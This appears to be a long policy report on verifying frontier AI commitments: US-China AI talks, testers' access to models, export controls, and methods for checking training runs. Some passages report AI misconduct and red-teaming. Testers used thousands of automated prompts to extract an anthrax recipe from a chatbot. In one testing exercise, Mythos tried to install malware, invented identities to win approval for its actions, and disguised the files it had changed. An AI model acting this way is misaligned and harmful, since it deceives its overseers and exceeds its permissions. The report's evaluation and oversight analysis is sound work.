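| What the talks are for | Preventing misunderstandings and, Bessent expects, sharing ways to test models before release | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |

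The two sides differ over the name partly because of Trump's preferences in wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the American claim that both leaders accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in purpose could matter more, because China could use talks about benefits to bring up American chip restrictions, which Washington would prefer to keep out of safety talks.

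Sharing test methods is also difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks tests for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. But it warns that learning how to test for such an ability can be close to learning how to build it.

The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but it is not clear whether it did. Trump and Xi discussed AI in a meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may count that as the dialogue's meeting. Reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of officials on AI. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries'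 new Board of Trade first met by video conference on 13 November.

The main AI result of the Shenzhen talks was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a strike or merely clicked to approve what a machine proposed.

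The incident channel was not working in mid-November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two countries still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The countries also have to decide which incidents to report. Triolo expects them to warn each other when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but might not be harmful enough to meet Chan's.

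Experience with other lines between the US and Chinese militaries is discouraging. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that China left a defence telephone link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Regular talks on safety at sea also stopped after Pelosi's visit and resumed 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The paper still recommends a bilateral channel for AI because the two countries lead the field.

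A warning channel alone would not verify anything, since each side could say what it liked. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, adds consultation and review after an incident, and includes technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry. The review could become a modest form of verification if it gave each side access to the other's records.

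### Would a neutral inspector help?

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington says it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government could assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. An American agency could examine the agent's logs, but Beijing would have little reason to believe its report. A technical team that both governments had approved beforehand might be more convincing. It would need to see the logs and report what was in them, but it would not need the power to bind anyone. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals in nuclear technology, went as far as creating a joint inspectorate.

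Secrecy is a stronger objection to the United States and China inspecting each other than to a neutral team inspecting both. Sceptics would answer that neither country would show its secrets to a neutral team, but if the United States does not trust a Swiss inspector with a model's weights, it will trust a Chinese one even less.

Technology might offer a way around this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods by which one country could prove the result of a computation on its private data without revealing the data. If these methods work well enough for China to check the United States, a third party could probably use them too. The host states would still have to agree to the checks, but the methods would not require them to do the checking themselves.

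### The countries left out

A bilateral deal also leaves other countries exposed to risks they have no say over. Under a US-China channel, OpenAI's intrusion into Medicare would not have entitled Australia to a warning. TechCentral makes a similar complaint about Hassabis's proposed standards body, which would give African governments no voice in deciding which models reach their markets. The host states could share what they learn with other countries, but they would choose what to share.

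Six of the Seoul signatories are based outside the United States and China: Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. The two powers could reasonably leave these companies for later if they are well behind the leaders. But if a deal slowed American and Chinese developers, companies elsewhere would have more chance to catch up and investors would have more reason to fund them, so leaving them out would matter more.

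Host states also lose most of their power over a model once its developer publishes the weights, because they cannot recall the copies. China's leading developers increasingly publish theirs. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access and released his company's latest model openly. To enforce a promise about such a model, China would have to act before its release, and other countries would have to trust that it had.

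### What would count against the position

Sceptics of intermediate bodies make two claims, that outsiders cannot verify frontier AI commitments and that the host states can. The first has more evidence. The US government has refused global oversight and restricted what an ally may see, and the European Commission has not yet publicly evaluated a frontier model. The evidence for the second is so far limited to talks between the two powers, an unwritten understanding and a channel that was not yet operational in November. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

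The first claim would be much weaker if the Commission examined an American model over the US government's objections and established something the developer had not disclosed. An evaluation that the US government quietly allowed would be weaker evidence against the claim, because most sceptics accept that outsiders can verify what a host state lets them see. The position would also be weaker if the United States and China let a third party inspect even one data centre, or keep the records from monitoring equipment there.

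The second claim can be tested sooner. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the channel still isn't working after that, or if a serious incident between the two countries passes without a warning, it will be harder to argue that other governments should leave verification to them.

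## Can such a body get access to models and data centres?

Supporters of regional and multilateral bodies expect the law, or the size of a market, to make developers grant access. They argue that a company that wants European customers will have to admit European testers, and that it will find many governments harder to refuse than one. Sceptics reply that outsiders can examine a model only for as long as the developer and its host state allow.

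Three cases from 2026 are relevant to this dispute. They involve different kinds of access, and a body with one kind may lack the others.

| Kind of access | What a tester can learn from it | What it rests on in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | The developer's terms of service, for any customer |
| Use without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round them | Goodwill, for UK AISI; statute, for the European Commission |
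| Internal documents and logs | What the developer knew and what its agents did | Statute, for the Commission; contract, for private auditors and embedded assessors |
| Entry to a site | Whether the developer is running what it says it is running | Consent of the developer and the host state; no foreign or international body is known to have it |

If access depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. A contract binds the developer until the term ends, and a statute binds it for as long as it does business where the statute applies. The host state can interfere with access under any of these arrangements by forbidding the developer to share.

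### Britain and Mythos 5.1

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release with developers' permission. It is a directorate of a British ministry and has no statutory power to demand a model. It has publicised a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, but such memoranda are usually not legally binding.

For most of 2026, developers' goodwill was enough to get such a body access to models. UK AISI tested the first version of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, when few organisations outside the United States could. It was also among the groups that spent the weeks before Claude Fable 5's launch in June trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

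On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

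On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." The request had no known legal force, but according to enikos.gr's account of the Politico report, the companies had to choose between leaving out the British testers and displeasing the White House.

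It is not certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does, but the date of the request is not public, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The best evidence for a link is Anthropic's announcement of the model, in which the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

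The White House then reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported this on 11 October, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to unreleased models. According to NDTV Profit, he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models.

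The access at stake was use of a model before its release and without safeguards, the most revealing kind that any foreign government is known to have had. On 1 December UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026), so OpenAI at least is still cooperating. It is not clear whether AISI ran those tests before the model's release.

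Either the developer or the White House could withdraw this access, and both may have done so in September. The October reversal did not give Britain a right to access. Rozen reported for Reuters that developers can now share models early "without running afoul" of the Trump administration, but they are still free not to share. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, which was too late for a tester whose job is to find dangers before release.

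If the US government again insists on going first, how long its allies wait will depend partly on how fast American testers work. The government's testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It also began working with the leading companies under voluntary agreements, during Biden's presidency. Although the United States has used a statute to keep foreigners from accessing a model, its own testers have relied largely on developers' cooperation.

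### The Commission and Mythos

The European Commission has had a statute on its side since August. Its dealings with Anthropic began before that.

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and gave it to about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google. In May OpenAI approached the European Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access. The Decoder reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it. That month 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, calling for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have access.

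OpenAI's offer led to access within weeks, according to a CNBC report relayed in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Anthropic also made an offer, after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. It was willing to let ENISA use Mythos, but three obstacles remained.

One was on the European side. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains, since a tool that finds security flaws would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The two sides also had to agree on what Anthropic could see of the EU's systems through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. If ENISA used the model to look for weaknesses in European networks, Anthropic's records could end up listing them.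 The rules that let the Commission switch off a developer's logging would prevent this, but they apply only to formal evaluations under the AI Act.

StartupCafe reports that the EU also needed the US administration's approval for access, and that officials had at first opposed giving Mythos to any foreign government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to share Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with foreigners without a licence. The department withdrew the order at the end of the month, but access for foreign institutions remained unresolved, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

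The Commission's power to demand access took effect on 2 August. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and attributed this to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

On the public evidence, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access by agreement, and either Anthropic or Washington could have ended the arrangement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* mistakenly presents the testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, and says that Article 55 lets regulators examine models. Article 55 lists the duties of providers. The power to evaluate models is in Article 92, and the Commission has not said it used that power. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the Act's rules on models.

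The law may still have helped. Anthropic reached the agreement less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access, having failed to do so in the previous two months. The Commission has not said whether the new power led to the agreement. The developer's attitude seems to have mattered too, because OpenAI faced the same law and ENISA was using GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

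It is also unclear what ENISA can do with Mythos 5, because neither side has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, so ENISA probably has more access than an ordinary customer. But the Commission could demand far more access in a formal evaluation.

In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time as companies it had asked for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Euronews reported that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts of the summer's hacking incidents insufficient. The only access the Commission has publicly sought under the AI Act is to internal documents, and neither company can simply decline to answer.

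### What Washington ordered in June

The suspension of Fable 5 is the strongest case for the sceptics, but press accounts often simplify it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off.

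American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a French engineer in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models for every customer rather than try to separate users by nationality. Some requests came automatically from other companies' software, and Anthropic would have had to work out whether a foreigner was behind each one.

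The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told Congress that other government agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. By 26 June he had allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" (major American companies and government agencies) and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew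 them for both models, and customers began to regain access the next day.

The order cut off ordinary users abroad from a product they had paid for, but its effect on foreign testers was more serious. UK AISI had examined Fable 5 before launch with Anthropic's agreement, but from 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it examine the model again. The reported terms contain no exception for allied governments, safety research or testers working under contract. The licence requirement would also have applied to a non-American employee of an auditor in California.

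This access had depended on contracts and goodwill, and a statute overrode both. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to resist but complied the same evening.

According to a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, it is unsettled whether a provider has "exported" anything under the statute when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply. If a court decided that it had not, Washington would find it harder to stop foreign testers from using a model remotely, though it could probably still stop a developer from sending the weights abroad. The order's withdrawal left the question open.

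Washington could bar a regulator from an American model for years, because an order that covered only a few dozen foreign officials would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Lutnick's order, by contrast, took a model from hundreds of millions of people, and there is a limit to how long any government will hurt an American company by cutting off a successful product. Supporters of intermediate bodies can point out that Washington backed down in less than three weeks and also reversed its request about UK AISI. But the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool", according to TechCentral.

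Such an order could also conflict with the AI Act. If the Commission demanded access to Mythos 5 for an evaluation, and the US government required a licence but refused to grant one, Anthropic would have to risk an EU fine or break American law. It would almost certainly risk the fine, and if fined, it could ask the EU's courts to cancel the fine, arguing that it had no lawful way to comply.

### Released and unreleased models

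The Commission has a right to evaluate a model only if its provider has placed it on the EU market. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model, so the Commission could plausibly demand access to both, even though Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected users. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, it had not obviously placed that model on the EU market, so the Commission would struggle to claim a right to evaluate it.

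The same limit has complicated the inquiry into the summer's incidents, which happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a broader reading from a Commission official. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

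That reading would let the Commission investigate after an escape, but not examine the model beforehand, when officials might have prevented one. It is also narrower than Virkkunen's claim that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Companies that signed the Code of Practice must, however, send the AI Office a report on a model before they release it, so the Office will often read about a model before it has any clear right to test it.

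UK AISI, by contrast, can test some models before release but has no legal right to test any. A law would make it harder for developers to refuse access, and Britain could make testing a condition of selling there. But the US government could still forbid an American company to comply. A tougher law might also lose Britain some goodwill if developers began to treat the institute as a regulator.

A new board of allied states would have to get access through its members, because it would have no market of its own and would lack Britain's three years of experience working with developers. If the EU were a member, for example, the Commission might share evaluation results, as far as its duty to protect companies' secrets allowed.

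### Data centres

None of the three cases involved entering a building. Testers can study a model over the internet, but checking a promise to limit the computing power used in training may require someone to visit the data centres where the training happens.

Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. She considers access necessary but insufficient, because developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose that they made these decisions. A team working alongside a developer's engineers might see some of them being made.

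Most frontier developers are American, however, so most of these teams would work in the United States. The Commission can fine a company for what it does in California, but it cannot send officials into an office there unless the company and, in practice, the US government consent. Even with consent, their access would be fragile. Under the June order, a European official at Anthropic's headquarters would have lost access to Fable 5 that Friday evening, along with the company's own foreign staff.

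A regional body would have more power over data centres on its own territory, where its members' courts and police can enforce a right of entry. If a developer ran a model for European customers on computers in Ireland, the weights would be there too. But a developer that wanted to avoid inspection could serve Europe from elsewhere, and it would be even freer to choose where it trained its models.

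### An evaluation against a provider's wishes

The dispute about access will stay open until a body tries to examine something that a developer wants to withhold. The clearest test would be for the Commission to formally demand access, under Article 92, to a version without safeguards of an American model already on sale in Europe. The test would be informative only if the developer objected, because ENISA's arrangement already shows what a willing developer will provide.

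If the developer gave in, the supporters would have good evidence that a large market can secure access. If it preferred to pay a fine or withdraw the model from Europe, market size would look like a much weaker way to gain access. If the US government responded with another licence requirement, the sceptics would be right on their main point, because a valid European law would have failed against an American one.

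Even complete success would settle the question only for models on the market. For unreleased models, UK AISI is the body to watch. If Anthropic lets it test the next version of Mythos before release, October's reversal will have had some effect. If UK AISI again has to wait until American organisations are already using the model, Narayan's caution about permanence will have been justified.

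## Can such a body check what it is shown?

Even after a developer opens its systems to a verifier, the verifier still has to confirm that the documents match what the company did and that the model it tests is the one customers will use. It also has to rule out activity at undisclosed sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four parts. A developer or state first declares its large computing sites and what it ran on them. The verifier then checks that:

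- the declared work took place as described;
- the declared work complied with the rules;
- the declared sites did no other large-scale work;
- there are no undeclared sites.

Together, these checks are only as strong as the weakest one, because a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of secret sites, a rational cheat would build a secret site and have an 80% chance of going undetected. Almost everything existing bodies do concerns declared work.

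### Comparing a framework with conduct

The easiest check is to read a company's safety framework and look for evidence that the company did what it promised, such as dated test reports and records of who approved a release. This requires a few experts and a right to see internal documents, but no computing power. The AI Office and private auditors can do it now, and a new international board could too if companies gave it the documents.

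Vague promises limit what such a reading can establish, as Stelling and colleagues found with the Seoul frameworks. Records can also be selective or false, so a verifier needs to hear from the people who did the work. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees, in confidence, some of their employer's claims, and having them meet the verifier regularly in person so that the company cannot easily silence them. If employees are interviewed separately, inconsistencies between their accounts could expose a lie even if nobody meant to reveal it.

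These methods need no new technology, and a company that lied about how it trained a model might need many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a company or state could confine a violation to a small, vetted group, and fewer people will know what happened as AI takes over more of the engineering. OpenAI allows some outside assessors to speak freely only with approved employees, which removes much of the benefit.

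### Repeating a model evaluation

A verifier can repeat a developer's tests, or run better ones, to see whether the results hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties. The verifier has to be sure it has the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure what they are meant to measure.

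Confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, could help with the first two. The developer supplies its encrypted model, the tester supplies its encrypted questions, and the chip runs a program that both parties have inspected. Each side sees only the result, and a digital signature confirms which program ran. If the developer also serves customers this way, the tester can confirm that they are getting the model it tested. UK AISI has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

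This may be secure enough for a British institute and an American company that want to cooperate. It would not satisfy rival states, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that the confidentiality probably won't hold against every state. Similar hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification.

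UK AISI's record gives an idea of what good testers can establish. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes four experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but gave a step-by-step recipe after their algorithm sent it thousands of automated prompts. The institute's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. By then they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

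Later tests looked at what models do without being asked. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that in one exercise, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software and invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions. It then rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

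Results like these can refute a claim of safety much more easily than they can confirm one. Once testers have the anthrax recipe, the safeguard has failed, regardless of what the developer reported. If they had not obtained it, a more patient attacker might still have succeeded. Looking inside the model does not yet solve this problem. The UN board considers current techniques inadequate for proving to another party how a frontier model works. Testers can therefore seldom prove that a company has stayed below all its risk thresholds, though they can show that it has crossed one.

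### Auditing security

Companies have also promised to protect their models' weights from theft. An auditor can check who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice, and can hire specialists to attempt a break-in. Private firms already do such checks for banks and cloud providers, so a standards body could require them of frontier developers without developing many new methods.

Such an audit provides little evidence about what the most capable intelligence services could do. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that can spend billions of dollars and has physical access to the chips. An auditor that doesn't know how such an opponent works cannot imitate it. Bodies with links to intelligence agencies, such as UK AISI, which recruits from British agencies, therefore have an advantage. But the same links would make China less likely to accept UK AISI's verdict.

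Interviews may be enough to check less technical promises. For example, if a company says that most of its staff must follow a security practice, ordinary employees will know whether they do.

### Confirming the size of a training run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A treaty might set a limit in the same units. The number of operations in a training run is roughly:

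operations = *N* × *S* × *u* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *S* is the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that maximum they achieve in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose a developer declares a run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

An inspector could count the chips, look up their speed and use electricity records to estimate how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to verify. If the declared figure was 40% but the chips achieved 48%, the undeclared computation would amount to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a second model above the Act's threshold. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how efficiently the declared work should have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

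There are several ways to check the declaration.

| Method | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | The verifier repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the results | It needs computers that both sides trust, and a cheat may be able to forge records that pass |
| Sensors | Readings of power use or temperature show how hard the chips worked | They are imprecise, so a small hidden run could fit within the margin of error |
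| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data that chips send one another | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware, and encrypted data is unreadable without the key |
| Records signed by the chip | The chip logs what it ran and signs the log | Current chips are probably hackable, and replacing 4 million of them could cost $120 billion |
| Bandwidth limits | Chips work in small groups whose outside links are too slow for joint training | Inspectors need continuing physical access |

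Unlike the other methods, bandwidth limits prevent a large training run instead of measuring it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions only need to send out text. An inspector could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Those chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code, which makes it attractive for a treaty that bans large runs.

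Most of the other technical methods still need years of work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one tamper-resistant device for monitoring existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years, but making and installing enough of them would take longer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware could ever be used to verify states' promises to one another. Some expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

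Several imperfect methods may still work well together. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The human layers also protect the technical ones, since a colleague may report someone who tampers with a sensor. However, real methods are never wholly independent, and a state that controls its factories, data centres and police might defeat several at once.

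An intermediate body could help re-run samples. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly, and a third party could operate one. Baker and colleagues think the inspected side would more easily trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

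At present, a cooperative developer could let inspectors count its chips, install cameras and read its records. That would give them a rough total, which might be enough to show that a company had crossed a threshold by a wide margin, but would not be enough to catch a state that had planned to deceive them.

### Detecting an undeclared run

Suppose the same developer has another 4,000 chips at an undeclared site. At the same speed and utilisation, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and would cross the Act's threshold after about 72 days. If the site were outside Europe, a body that could inspect only European data centres would not see it, and the declared run could still pass every test.

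Looking for the building is unlikely to work. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and a developer could put one underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. It could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think searching might be effective for sites with more than 50,000 chips, over twelve times as many as in this example.

Some proposals favor tracking AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of them. A registry could record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards, and inspectors could ask to see a random sample.

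The sample can be small. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and the owners have secretly moved 4,000 of them. Each chip drawn at random then has a 96% chance of being where it should be, so if an inspector asks to see 75, the chance that all are present is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. Checking those 75 chips, fewer than one in a thousand, would therefore reveal the diversion about 95% of the time.

This calculation depends on a complete registry, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in use. The chips would need identifiers that are hard to copy, or the owner could show inspectors substitute chips. Inspectors would also need access to any place where a chip was supposed to be. A European registry would not show the 4,000 chips as missing if they had gone straight from Taiwan to a site in another region.

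The EU and the Netherlands could also help other countries look for hidden chip factories, even without a right to inspect data centres abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking those machines to prevent secret chip production.

Companies that rent out computing power could also report large training runs. In a scheme that the UN board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm that it had done so before supplying the chips. A regional version would be easy to evade, because a developer could rent chips in a country outside the scheme. The scheme also wouldn't cover a developer that used only its own chips.

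National intelligence agencies may have the best chance of finding a hidden site. An intermediate body would depend on the intelligence its members chose to share, and a member might withhold some to hide an ally's violation or protect a source. Whistleblowers could provide some independent information, but only if they knew of the body and trusted it to protect them.

### Staff and money

UK AISI is one of the largest and best-funded bodies of its kind. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Indian Express reports that it has roughly 100 staff, but its website lists more than 100 technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably higher.

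Britain is still expanding this work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, nearly twice its current annual budget, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

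No other government, including the American one, is known to spend as much as the UK on testing frontier models. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The EU AI Office has the power to demand access to a model, while UK AISI depends on developers agreeing to provide it. But the Office's safety team has only 38 people, well under half the number of specialists at UK AISI. The Office can hire outside experts, but it would have to compete for them with everyone else.

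Countries further down the list have fewer existing arrangements to build on. The World Internet Conference found that at most seven of the 24 countries it assessed (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It wants evaluation tools and standard methods made available to more countries.

### Pooling the testers

The institutes already have a network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China has its own institute but was not a founding member.

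The network's early joint tests were mainly about testing methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages and compared the judgements of automated graders with those of human reviewers. The third examined AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

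These exercises showed that results depend on apparently minor choices, such as how a tester words the instructions or how many attempts an agent gets. Two institutes can therefore give the same model different scores without either making a mistake. This is a serious problem for a verifier, because a developer that fails one institute's test could point to a pass from another, so the institutes have to agree on a testing method before they can issue a shared verdict.

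Pooling tests can reduce duplication. Kenya's testers can examine a model in Swahili while Britain's work on cyberattacks, and each can use the other's findings. A small institute can also learn from a larger one instead of designing every test itself. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. Joint tests of an unreleased model would need that permission, and a developer might refuse to give ten governments the access it would give one.

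Pooling would not create much new capacity either. At recent exchange rates the American centre's $10 million a year is about £7.5 million, which would add only 11% to Britain's budget. A joint body would at first consist largely of British testers working for other countries, and the British government would have to agree to that.

### Tests that go out of date

Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told peers in July that 12 months in AI is equivalent to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. He was worried that a merger of government departments would slow UK AISI down. At his rate of about four months per generation, an international exercise that took eight months from its first planning meeting to its published result would describe a model two generations old.

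A small team with access can work much faster. UK AISI published its findings on the first version of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But a quick test is valid only for the version and tools it covered. A model that cannot break into a network by itself may be able to when a developer adds better software around it, and attackers keep finding new ways past safeguards. A certificate should therefore name the version tested and lapse when the developer makes a substantial change.

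### What can be checked at the end of 2026

The promises that companies made at Seoul and those that states might make to one another differ greatly in how far anyone could verify them today.

| Commitment | Can a verifier check it now? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow its procedures | Yes, if the framework is specific and the records are open | The AI Office, auditors or an international board |
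| Test a model before release | Yes, but passing does not prove that the model is safe | UK AISI and the few other bodies with skilled testers |
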